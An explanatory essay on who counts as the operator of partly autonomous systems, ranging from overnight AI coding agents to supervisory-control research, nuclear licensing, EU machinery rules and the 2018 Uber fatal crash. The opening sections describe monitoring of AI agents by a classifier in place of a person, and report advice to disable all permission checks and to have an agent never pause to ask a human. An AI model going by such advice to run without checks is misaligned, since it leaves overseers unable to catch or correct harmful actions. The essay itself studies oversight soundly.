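# Who counts as the human operator of a partly autonomous system

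## What "operator" means and how people supervise machines

A partly autonomous system is a machine or program that a person starts and that then does most of its work alone, involving people only occasionally. Examples include automated chemical plants, robotaxis, delivery drones and AI coding tools. The operator is, roughly, whoever counts as running the system. Laws, safety standards and contracts give the operator duties, such as watching the system, stepping in when it fails or paying for damage, but they differ on who the operator is. This disagreement hardly mattered when one person stood at one machine, but it matters more when that person is in another building or asleep.

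At 10 p.m. one evening in 2026, Kai Zhou, a software engineer at the driverless-vehicle company Nuro, started a coding agent. It ran until 5 a.m., probably while he slept, and in the morning he had three pull requests (proposed changes to the code) to review. A software agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools; a coding agent's tools are mainly a code editor and a command line. Zhou used Claude Code, a product of the AI company Anthropic. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes his experience on Anthropic's own blog. It is good evidence that engineers work this way, but weak evidence about how often overnight runs go badly, because the seller is describing a satisfied customer.

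Other people run agents in the same way. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released a small program that lets an agent improve the training of a language model by trial and error. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that his own agent ran 700 experiments in two days. Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, left the program on overnight, and it ran 37 experiments and achieved a 19% performance gain. In *autoresearch*, Karpathy (2026) advises users to disable all permission checks first and to expect about 100 experiments per night's sleep. According to the software vendor Verdent, his instruction file also forbids the agent to stop and ask whether to continue, because "The human might be asleep".

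Did Zhou operate the agent between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m.? That depends on which of at least four meanings the word carries.

### Four senses of "operator"

The oldest meaning of "operator" is the person at the controls. An elevator operator sees a passenger about to step in and presses "door open" to reverse the automatic closing. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), a workshop report for the US National Research Council, gives this as the simplest case of a person supervising an automatic machine. The elevator operator is present, watching, and able to act within a second or so. A modern counterpart is California's "test driver", who, under the state Department of Motor Vehicles' 2026 rules, *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, sits in the driver's seat, monitors the road, supervises the automation and must be able to take over immediately.

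The same rules also use "operate" of a company, in the sense that an airline operates a route. The permit for driverless testing goes to a manufacturer that "operates an autonomous test vehicle" with nobody in the driver's seat.

A third meaning depends on who switches the system on. California Legislature's *CA AB1777*, a bill from the 2023–2024 session, reproduces the state Vehicle Code's definition of the operator as the person in the driver's seat or, if nobody sits there, the person who "causes the autonomous technology to engage". The definition does not require the operator to watch the system. Under the DMV's rules, a robotaxi passenger who summons a vehicle or enters a destination "does not engage the technology" and so is not the operator. California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), an earlier version of the rules, had a single "remote operator" who might or might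 not be able to drive the car remotely. The 2026 text splits this role into remote driver and remote assistant.

Anthropic uses "operator" for a party even further from the controls. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, defines operators as the companies and individuals that access Claude through Anthropic's programming interface, usually to build a product. A business that puts Claude into a customer-service app is an operator, and the customer typing into the app is a user. Operators in this sense often do not watch conversations as they happen, but by accepting Anthropic's usage policies they take on responsibility for appropriate use on their platforms. Being an operator depends on a party's role, not on what kind of entity it is, so one developer can be both operator and user. An operator need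 not be human either, since an instance of Claude that directs others as subagents acts as their operator, their user or both.

Zhou was the operator in the sense that he switched the system on, but for seven hours he was not at the controls. If any organisation operated the agent as an airline operates a route, it was presumably Nuro, though Anthropic supplied both the model and the software around it. In Anthropic's vocabulary, Zhou looks most like a user, because he gave his instructions through a product that Anthropic had built.

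### Supervisory control

Engineers have studied people in Zhou's position for decades. They call the arrangement supervisory control, in which a person sets a machine's goals, watches it and occasionally steps in, while a computer handles the moment-to-moment control. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave the idea its best-known form. The name comes from an analogy with managing staff, where a supervisor gives general directions and subordinates turn them into detailed actions, then report a summary of the results. Askell and Carlsmith's document uses a similar analogy, comparing the operator to a business owner who takes on a worker from a staffing agency with its own rules of conduct.

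In the strict sense of the term, the computer must close a control loop by itself, meaning that it acts, senses the result and adjusts with only a blanket authorisation from the person supervising it. A coding agent meets that condition. Anthropic's glossary for Claude Code describes a cycle in which the agent gathers context, takes an action, verifies the result and repeats until the task is done. A chatbot that writes code for a person to paste in and run does not close the loop.

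Sheridan and Hennessy divide the supervisor's own work into five functions:

1. Planning: deciding what the computer should do automatically, and when to shut it down.
2. Teaching, or "instructing" in the 1984 report: putting the plan into the computer.
3. Monitoring: watching the automatic operation and making small adjustments.
4. Intervening: breaking into the automatic control to stop a task, start another or deal with an emergency.
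5. Learning: drawing lessons from the run for the next plan.

In a later short essay in *Automation*, Sheridan adds a sixth function, diagnosing problems, between monitoring and intervening. The functions also run at different speeds. Adjustments during monitoring happen at very short intervals, going from an intervention back to new instructions takes longer, and going from learning back to planning takes longest.

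Zhou did the planning before 10 p.m. His team gives overnight agents tasks with a measurable score. An agent might study the cases that the evaluation suite marks as misses by the driving software, draft a proposal, run experiments and continue as long as the score improves. Claude Code also has a plan mode, in which the agent reads and proposes but edits no source files until the user approves. People seem to take this step seriously. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests to approve a single action. Most single actions are probably harmless, which accounts for some of the gap.

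People teach the agent through the opening request, a file of standing instructions that it loads at the start of every session, and permission rules that allow, deny or require approval for particular commands. Nuro's engineers forbid the most dangerous commands, including recursive deletion. In Karpathy's program, teaching is nearly the whole of the human job, since the person edits only a file of instructions and the agent edits the code. When a long session outgrows the model's working memory, Claude Code automatically summarises the conversation. The standing file survives, but instructions given only in conversation may be lost.

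The night run differs most from the older pattern in how it was monitored. Zhou used auto mode, in which a second AI model, a classifier, reviews each action in his place and blocks those that look harmful. By day he still keeps three or four sessions open and checks on them when he needs to. Sheridan and Hennessy had already described one supervisor serving many low-level controllers, and the number of machines one person can supervise at the same time is now called fan-out. At night, though, no person was watching, and the classifier has a narrower job than a supervisor. It can stop a destructive command, but the only check on whether the research was heading anywhere useful was the score, until Zhou returned in the morning.

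A user can in principle interrupt Claude Code at any point, and can reach a running session from a phone, but has to be awake to do it. Afterward, the user can undo the agent's file edits with restore points that Claude Code saves, but rewinding generally doesn't reverse changes the agent made by running shell commands, and it cannot recall an email the agent has sent.

Zhou could learn from the three pull requests and the session transcript. Sheridan and Hennessy had imagined a computer that would keep its operating history so that operators could ask what happened and when. Claude Code also writes notes from the user's corrections and loads them in the next session, so the software takes over part of this fifth function too.

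Zhou performed the slow functions and handed off the fast one. His willingness to go to bed doesn't show that this was safe. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that operators act on how trustworthy a machine seems, which may differ from how trustworthy it is. They cite an experiment in which relative novices handed a task to a computer although they could do it better and faster themselves. The engineers in Vorwerck's account vary their supervision with the stakes, which is better evidence of judgement. Zhou goes back to reviewing each item himself when the agent comments on a colleague's code. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, checks every call by hand when the agent is working on live infrastructure.

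### In, on and out of the loop

A simpler vocabulary describes where the person stands in relation to the machine's cycle of sensing and acting. DiNapoli (2026) gives the common usage in *The End of the Loop*, an article on military AI. "In the loop" suggests that a human is directly involved, "on the loop" means that a human oversees an otherwise automated process, and "off" or "out of the loop" means that no human takes part. DiNapoli acknowledges the appeal of these terms but calls the picture simplified.

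Definitions differ by field. In 2012, Human Rights Watch classified weapons by how much authority a human has over their use of force. A weapon has a human in the loop if it can use force only on a human command, and on the loop if a human can override it. But if supervision is so limited that the human is effectively out of the loop, the weapon counts as fully autonomous. For cars, Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving*, found no consensus on what "out of the loop" meant. They proposed definitions based on whether the driver has physical control and how far the driver is monitoring the situation.

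An engineer who must approve each command is in the loop if the test is authority. The same engineer is on the loop when the system runs in auto mode and they check it from their desk from time to time. An engineer who falls asleep still has the authority to override the system but can't use it. Merat and colleagues' test, which is based on monitoring, then seems the better guide, and it puts the engineer out of the loop. By that test, someone who clicks "approve" without reading is also hard to describe as in the loop, even though no command runs without the click.

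### The levels of driving automation

Road vehicles have the most developed terms for dividing work between person and machine. The terms come from J3016, a standard of the engineering body SAE International, and California's rules adopt them with little change. The dynamic driving task is all the real-time work of driving, including steering, braking, and detecting and classifying objects and events, but not choosing the destination. Fallback is what the person or the system does when the automation fails or leaves its operational design domain, the conditions it was built for. The minimal risk condition is the stable, stopped state that the person or the system brings the vehicle to when the trip cannot or should not continue. J3016 defines six levels of driving automation according to which of these parts the person does and which the system does.

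| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Person | Person | Person |
| 1 | System does one, person the other | Person | Person |
| 2 | System | Person | Person |
| 3 | System, in limited conditions | System | Person, when the system asks |
| 4 | System, in limited conditions | System | System |
| 5 | System, wherever a person could drive | System | System |

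The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute (VTTI, 2017) gives adaptive cruise control, which manages only speed, as an example of a Level 1 feature. The important boundary is between Levels 2 and 3. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee for the standard, told SAE International in a 2021 interview that there is no level in between. A person using General Motors' Super Cruise or Tesla's Autopilot, both Level 2 at the time, was still driving and had to pay attention throughout. At Level 3 the person may do other things but must stay ready to take over, and Wendling stressed that the car has to manage every time-critical situation before it hands back control. A Level 3 car may sometimes pull over unaided, but it cannot guarantee this, for example on a bridge with no shoulder. At Level 4 the system must perform the fallback itself.

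J3016 covers only road vehicles, but its idea of fallback also applies to Zhou's night. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. This resembles Level 3, except that the fallback-ready person is in bed. The consequence is usually milder than on a road, where a stopped car can block traffic, because a coding agent can wait until morning for an answer.

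### Four questions for every case

None of these vocabularies is enough by itself to identify the operator. Four plainer questions apply equally to a furnace, a drone and a coding agent: who starts the system, who watches it, who can change what it does and how quickly they can do so, and who is accountable for harm.

Zhou started the agent at Nuro. Between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m., a classifier checked each of its actions and could block one before it ran, but nobody supervised the work as a whole. Zhou could have redirected the agent at once if he was awake, but if he was asleep he could do nothing until morning. He could still reject a pull request then, but it would be too late to prevent anything the agent had already done outside the code. Kunsman says of his own work with the tool that "you're still responsible for what happens", but this is one engineer's professional ethic and doesn't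 settle what Nuro or Anthropic would owe an injured outsider.

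## Industrial plants and driverless machinery

Refineries, chemical works and power stations handed routine control to computers decades ago but kept people in the control room. The operator there is the person at the controls, although the computer does most of the controlling on an ordinary shift. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that this arrangement can make the person's job harder. The paper contains little new data, so its claims need checking against experiments.

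### Bainbridge's argument

The argument is that a designer who thinks people are unreliable automates whatever can be automated and leaves the operator "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". Nobody chose these tasks because people are good at them. They are mostly watching for faults and dealing with any that appear.

Dealing with a fault takes manual skill. When experienced operators move a process to a new level, they make few adjustments and the output settles smoothly. Beginners overshoot, correct and overshoot again. The skill fades without practice, so an expert who has spent years watching a computer run the process may have become a beginner. The operator usually has to take over when something is already wrong with the plant, and then needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

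Diagnosis has the same problem. People remember what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, which a classroom course doesn't provide. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of the time depended on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire.

Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to respond quickly to an alarm doesn't have that time and has to decide with minimal information.

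The operator's remaining task is to monitor the system. Citing laboratory work by Norman Mackworth, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a written log doesn't solve this, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in. A more basic problem is that operators can't check the computer's decisions in real time, because the company installed it to decide faster and weigh more variables than a person can. At best, they can judge whether the results look acceptable.

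Bainbridge's remedies depend on how fast a failure develops. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the plant should shut itself down. If a response can wait several minutes, a person can work out what is happening and act. If the failure develops within seconds, only a reliable automatic response will work, and if engineers can't build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they shouldn't build the plant. Operators also need regular practice, either at the real controls for part of each shift or on a simulator. The most successful systems, where people almost never have to step in, may therefore need the most spending on training.

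### Testing the argument

Mackworth's clock test came out of wartime concern about radar operators who missed targets. Participants watched a pointer step around a blank dial once a second for two hours. They had to press a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance, which happened twelve times each half hour. They missed roughly 15% of these jumps in the first half hour and a little over 25% in each later half hour.

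The decline is real, but "impossible" is too strong, since people still caught nearly three-quarters of the signals at the end. That is still far too few for a plant where one missed fault could cause an explosion, so I think the argument for alarms still holds. Serious plant faults are much rarer than the 24 signals an hour in the test, which probably makes them harder to catch, but control-room staff also have colleagues, alarms and other work to keep them alert. The cause of the decline is also disputed. Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in 2016 that much of the evidence for a loss of perceptual sensitivity could instead reflect people becoming less willing to report a signal.

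In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested how people take over from failed automation. Participants made navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that recommends choices from stored rules, at five levels of automation from fully manual to fully automatic. Then the expert system failed and they had to decide alone. Those with a poorer grasp of the situation took longer to decide after the failure. Participants who had kept more control lost less of that grasp. The researchers thought the most likely cause of the loss was the shift from working on the problem to passively receiving answers. The result supports Bainbridge on knowledge of the current state, but the experiment was far too short to show much about skills that fade over years.

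In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and David Kaber gave 30 people a simulated control task and made the automation fail several times. While the automation worked, performance improved most when the computer carried out the actions, but when it failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well. Performance was also worse when person and computer generated options jointly than when either did so alone.

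Onnasch and colleagues found the same pattern when they pooled 18 experiments in 2014. More automation generally went with better routine performance and worse performance after the automation failed. The best objection comes from the industry Bainbridge was writing about. In 2020, Jamieson and Skraaning reported that they did not find this trade-off among licensed operators in a realistic nuclear plant simulator. I think the effect is well supported for people with brief training on simple tasks but uncertain for professional crews. Bainbridge's argument could explain this difference, because nuclear crews get the regular practice her paper recommends.

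*The ironies of human factors* (2025) raises a different kind of objection, to the whole discipline. It argues that engineers treat the variability of human performance as a liability to control, even though training, procedures and automation would rarely work without it. Bainbridge had similarly noticed that plants train operators to follow instructions, then rely on their intelligence because written procedures can't cover every event.

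### Who may run a reactor

In a US nuclear plant, who counts as the operator depends on licensing. The company has a licence for the plant, and each person who handles the controls needs a personal one from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The Code of Federal Regulations (2026) limits "controls" to equipment that directly affects the reactor's power level or its reactivity, which is roughly the tendency of the chain reaction to speed up or slow down. The personal licence requirement has exceptions for trainees and for people loading fuel while supervised by a senior operator, who has a higher grade of licence.

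*Conditions of licenses* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2025) requires an operator to work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep a licence active. Someone who falls short must complete 40 hours on shift under supervision before resuming. According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of the same code, those hours must include a full plant tour and the shift handover procedures. Operators also go through requalification training and have a medical examination every two years. These conditions deal fairly directly with fading skills and with taking over without knowing the plant's current state, but they can't give operators practice at an accident that nobody has foreseen.

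Staffing rules elsewhere in the eCFR require a licensed operator or senior operator at the controls whenever a nuclear plant is running. A senior operator must also be in the control room. The minimum shift for a single running reactor is two senior operators and two operators. Two running reactors that share a control room need two senior operators and three operators.

*Guidance on Being Operator at the Controls of a Nuclear Power Plant* (NRC, 1976) recommended that the operator at the controls have a clear view of the panels and alarms and be able to reach them. Except in an emergency, the operator should not leave the marked area, even to talk to a colleague, until a qualified replacement has been briefed and has taken over. No one should be the operator at the controls of two reactors at once, so fan-out is limited to one reactor per person. The guide described an acceptable way to comply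 and was not binding. The NRC issued its third revision in 2008.

The licensed operator at the controls can, acting alone, adjust the reactor's power and start safety systems by hand, within the plant's procedures. Anyone using other equipment that could affect the reactor's power needs that operator's knowledge and consent. But the operator can't set aside the plant's licence conditions alone. In an emergency, the company may depart from them if public safety immediately requires it and no adequate permitted action is apparent, but a senior operator must approve the departure first.

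### Reactors that need no human action

All of this assumes that the reactor may need a person. Some newer designs are meant to stay safe without one, for example by using natural circulation to carry heat away. A separate set of NRC rules, Part 53, can accommodate them. According to *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors* (Beveridge & Diamond, 2026), the commissioners approved the final version on 26 March 2026, and it appeared in the Federal Register on 30 March. *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* (2026), by the law firm Hogan Lovells, explains that the rules took effect on 29 April and that companies can choose whether to use them.

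Part 53 divides plants into two classes. An "interaction-dependent-mitigation facility" relies on people to limit the effects of some accidents, and its operators and senior operators need individual licences much as before. A "self-reliant-mitigation facility" does not rely on people for this. *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* (eCFR, 2026) requires a company seeking that class to show that the plant meets its safety criteria without counting on human action, in both the risk assessment and the division of work between people and machines. The company must also show that the safety features withstand credible human mistakes, both wrong actions and failures to act, and that the plant needs no important human action as a backup layer of protection.

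Such a plant still has an operator, called a "generally licensed reactor operator". *Generally licensed reactor operators* (eCFR, 2026) grants a licence to "any individual employed in a position that may involve" handling the controls, provided that the person observes the rule's restrictions. A person gets the licence with the job, without the NRC issuing it individually, and loses it on leaving the job (*Cessation of individual applicability*, eCFR, 2026).

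These operators are licensed automatically, but the company must train and examine them in programmes that the NRC has approved. It must take anyone who fails a requalification examination off duty until they have retrained and passed. *Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs* (eCFR, 2026) sets out these rules and also requires practice at the controls of the plant or a simulator. The company reports the operators' names to the NRC each year, and the NRC can suspend an individual's licence for misconduct.

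The bigger change is where the operator has to be. Part 53 requires enough of these operators to monitor fuelled reactors continually and to keep someone responsible for the plant at all times. *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* (eCFR, 2026) requires that they receive the plant's data, be able to send out staff promptly, and be able to start a reactor shutdown immediately "from their location". This ties the shutdown control to the person rather than to a marked area in front of a panel. The staffing plan, which the NRC must approve, sets the number of operators, so the company has to justify its fan-out. Someone with engineering expertise must also be available to the shift for situations that the procedures and training don't cover. Even a plant designed to need nobody has some of these situations, which are the leftovers that Bainbridge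 described.

Software can also take over some of the operator's authority. Under *Facility licensee requirements* (eCFR, 2026), a plant may change its output automatically in response to outside signals, such as demand from the grid, if unsafe requests can be refused immediately. The refusal can come from an operator, an automated control system, or an automatic protection system with conservative limits.

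A generally licensed operator can approve an emergency departure from the plant's licence conditions, which an ordinary operator at an older plant can't do. The generally licensed operator has more discretion even though the plant depends on them less, apparently because Part 53 merges the two grades of operator into one. I think this is defensible. If the designers are right, the operator's mistakes can't disable the plant's protection, but someone has to be able to act if the designers are wrong and the plant is in a situation that nobody planned for.

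It is less certain that this person would still have the skill to act. Part 53 requires a programme to keep operators proficient and familiar with the plant's status. This is the right kind of remedy, but the rule is too new to have an operating record. The rules for older plants may also change, since the NRC (2026) proposed a broad overhaul of reactor licensing and oversight on 1 July.

### The supervisor in EU machinery law

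The EU's Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, sets safety requirements that manufacturers must meet before they sell a machine in the EU, including a driverless one. It applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. The first printed version gave the date as 14 January, which the EU later corrected.

The word "operator" is very broad here. It covers anyone who installs, operates, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves machinery, so a cleaner can be an operator. A "driver" is an operator responsible for a machine's movement, whether riding on it, walking beside it or guiding it by remote control. (The regulation also uses "economic operator" for manufacturers, importers and distributors, who may never go near the machine.)

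The regulation adds the term "supervisor" for someone who monitors a driverless truck from an office, because none of these terms describes that person. Autonomous mobile machinery is mobile machinery with a mode in which it performs all its essential safety functions "without permanent interaction of an operator". The supervisor is the "person responsible for the supervision" of such a machine. The supervisory function is "remote non-permanent supervision" through a device that receives information or alerts and can send "limited orders".

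Where a machine needs this function, the manufacturer has to build it so that the supervisor can:

- get a complete and accurate view of what the machine is doing, where it is moving and whether it is safely positioned;
- receive an alert about any unforeseen or dangerous situation, present or impending, that calls for intervention;
- stop the machine, start it, or send it to a safe position and a safe state.

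The supervisor can give no other orders through this function. The function must accept the permitted orders only when the supervisor can see, directly or indirectly, the area where the machine moves and works, and when the machine's protective devices are working. The machine must not be able to run if the supervisory function isn't active.

This last requirement partly addresses Bainbridge's question about who notices when an alarm has stopped working. If the link to the supervisor fails, the machine stops, so nobody has to notice the failure. The requirement gives less protection against an alarm that is on but fails to detect a danger, because a supervisor who relies on alerts may have no reason to look.

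A supervisor in this sense does much less than the supervisor in Sheridan's account of supervisory control, who also plans the work and teaches the machine. The regulation doesn't require a licence, minimum practice hours or continual watching, and it doesn't limit how many machines one person may supervise. This is partly because it regulates products, while separate legislation sets employers' duties to train and protect workers. The physical risks also differ, since a stopped warehouse truck is usually safe, but a reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down and must still be cooled.

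### A driverless truck stops in a warehouse

Suppose a driverless pallet truck detects a fallen box in an aisle at 2 a.m., stops and raises an alert. The supervisor is doing paperwork in an office across the site, which the regulation permits because it does not require permanent supervision. Because the truck has already stopped, the supervisor has time to look at the screen and understand the scene before acting.

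The supervisor can leave the truck where it is, restart it or send it to a safe position, but can't steer it around the box. If shelving blocks the camera's view of the aisle, the system should also refuse to restart the truck, and someone has to walk over to it. A technician who then adjusts a sensor counts as an operator. If the technician moves the truck out of the aisle with a handheld control, they are also its driver. The supervisor is responsible for supervising the truck throughout, but is never its driver.

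Stopping safely is harder in a mine. A loaded haul truck that stops on a ramp may have other trucks coming up behind it, so the manufacturer and the mine have to work out in advance what a safe position is. A radio failure could stop the whole fleet at once and leave one supervisor to deal with all the trucks. The 1976 nuclear guidance avoided this problem by giving each operator one reactor, but the Machinery Regulation lets the employer decide how many machines each supervisor oversees.

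Suppose the warehouse supervisor restarts the truck and it hits a worker crouching behind the box. If the camera couldn't show the worker, the first thing to examine is the manufacturer's design, because the supervisor was supposed to have a complete and accurate view. If the worker was plainly visible, the first thing to examine is the supervisor's conduct, and then the employer's decision about how many other trucks the supervisor had to look after at 2 a.m.

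## The safety driver in Uber's fatal 2018 crash

A test car moving at 45 mph gives its supervisor no time to think, unlike a driverless pallet truck that has stopped in an aisle. Companies testing automated cars have therefore often put a safety driver, called a "test driver" in California's rules, behind the wheel to watch the automation and take over at once if it errs. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking down. Vasquez later pleaded guilty to a crime, but prosecutors never charged Uber.

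The pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at 9:58 p.m., away from any crosswalk. The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents but does not assign legal fault. In two consecutive sentences, the NTSB applied the word "operated" to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, which ran the test programme, and "operator" to Vasquez, who sat in the driver's seat.

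### What the car detected

The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Uber's software did all the driving on a mapped test route. It had been in control for about 19 minutes when the radar first detected Herzberg, about 350 feet ahead.

| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects an object; software classifies it as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
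| 5.2 | Lidar detects an unknown object; software treats it as stationary | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches between vehicle and unknown object; predicted path switches between stationary and straight along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classification changes to bicycle, still not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it | Looking down |
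| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; too late to steer around it | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Alarm sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Automation disengages | Turns the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg, but its software failed to predict her path. The software estimated an object's path from its type and earlier positions, and it discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. Herzberg's classification kept changing, so the software repeatedly treated her as a new object with no history of movement. It could predict a path across the middle of a road only for something it had continuously classified as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one. Uber had reason to expect people to cross away from crosswalks, because its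 cars had driven this route about 50,000 times and its safety drivers told investigators that they met people doing so.

### The braking that Uber had ruled out

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that needed braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 0.71 g, or a very abrupt change in braking. Uber had programmed a one-second pause for emergencies, called "action suppression", during which the car would not brake. The pause gave the software time to check that the hazard was real and the safety driver time to take over, but the car gave no alert when the pause began.

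If the hazard was still there after the pause, the car braked hard only if this would prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise, Uber had designed it to sound an alarm and slow gradually, even if braking hard would make the collision less severe.

Uber told investigators it worried about false alarms, which could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The board accepted that a pause might be technically reasonable in an experimental system, but only if other safeguards could compensate for it. But Uber disabled Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands.

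Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road. Its standard system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result, but in a track test by the British organisation Thatcham Research, the standard car also avoided a dummy pedestrian or slowed significantly before hitting it. With Volvo's system off, the car depended on Vasquez, and its alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

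### The seconds Vasquez had

Uber told safety drivers to watch the road and the software, keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and intervene in an emergency. They also had to record unusual events on a tablet.

A camera inside the car showed Vasquez looking toward the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked there 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. Her longest look, on the same stretch of road one lap earlier, lasted 26.5 seconds. Vasquez told investigators that her own phone was in her purse and that she had been using the tablet just before the crash. But the tablet had recorded no input from her for 19 minutes, and her video-streaming account had been playing a television show since 9:16 p.m.

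Nothing blocked the safety driver's view of Herzberg from the moment the radar detected her. But the car was then finishing a curve, and drivers in a curve don't usually look far outside their own lane. The board therefore thought that even an attentive driver might not have noticed Herzberg until 3.9 seconds before impact, when the road straightened and the car was 243 feet away. It concluded that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice her and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

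The lower figure seems to be a slight underestimate. The board seems to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds needed to stop from the 3.9 seconds remaining, but a car takes longer to cover the same distance when braking than at a constant speed. The car needed about 70 feet to stop from 44 mph with the braking force that police measured at the site. That left the driver about 173 feet, or 2.7 seconds, to notice Herzberg and start braking.

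Police also tested visibility at night, with an officer standing in for Herzberg. A colleague driving the Uber car could see the officer from 637 feet. The driver was travelling at 5 mph and knew what to look for, so the test is good evidence that Herzberg was visible but weak evidence of when a driver at normal speed would have noticed her.

Unlike an ordinary driver, a safety driver also has to judge whether the car will slow down by itself. Uber expected its safety drivers to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not just because the software had misclassified something. Someone watching carefully might therefore have spent part of those 2.7 seconds waiting to see whether the car would react. Even so, braking a little late would have reduced the speed of the impact, and Vasquez was not looking at the road until the last second.

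### How the board divided the causes

The NTSB found that the probable cause was that the safety driver failed to monitor the road and the automation because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed three contributing failures by Uber: inadequate assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of safety drivers, and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to watch a reliable machine less closely. The board attributed all three to Uber's inadequate safety culture. It also named as contributing factors Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of testing.

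The failure of oversight was partly due to staffing. Until autumn 2017, Uber had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and the other to record events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to the safety driver, after installing a tablet that made recording simpler. Uber said this let it run more cars. In the board's view, the second person had also been a backup who might spot a hazard and whose presence reminded the safety driver to pay attention. The change also gave the safety driver a legitimate reason to look away from the road.

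Uber could have used the camera inside each car to check on its safety drivers, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. They still caught 18 drivers breaking the company's phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018, and Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed footage of Vasquez, who had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode and received a performance award.

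In Bainbridge's terms, the safety driver was in effect the alarm, and nobody would notice if she stopped watching. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again. It also installed a camera system that sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor when the safety driver looks away for several seconds.

In a separate statement, Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, wrote that the managers had been complacent too. He said that Vasquez had known about the phone ban, and that Uber had dropped the second person because everything was going so well.

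### The prosecution

Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County because Maricopa had earlier taken part in a public safety campaign with Uber, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). Yavapai County Attorney Polk (2019) wrote on 4 March 2019 that there was "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part. She gave no reasons, so it is unclear whether she thought that Uber had behaved acceptably or that a crime would be too hard to prove against a company. She made her decision eight months before the NTSB adopted its findings on staffing and oversight.

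Polk returned the case to Maricopa County to consider other charges. She recommended an expert analysis of the crash video to establish what the person in the driver's seat should have seen, and when. She thought the video probably did not show accurately what had happened.

In September 2020, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, a felony with a minimum prison term of one year, according to the television station KTNV. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as Newsday (2023) reported. The conviction was for an "undesignated felony", which could become a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

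*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in such a situation. By the NTSB's timings, an attentive safety driver would have had at least two seconds to respond, which suggests that a better question is whether Uber could reasonably rely on one person to stay attentive for a whole shift. No jury considered either question, because the criminal case ended in a plea and Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family.

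### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that people near a complex automated system can instead protect the system's reputation by absorbing the blame for its failure. Responsibility in these cases "may be misattributed to a human actor who had limited control" over what the system did.

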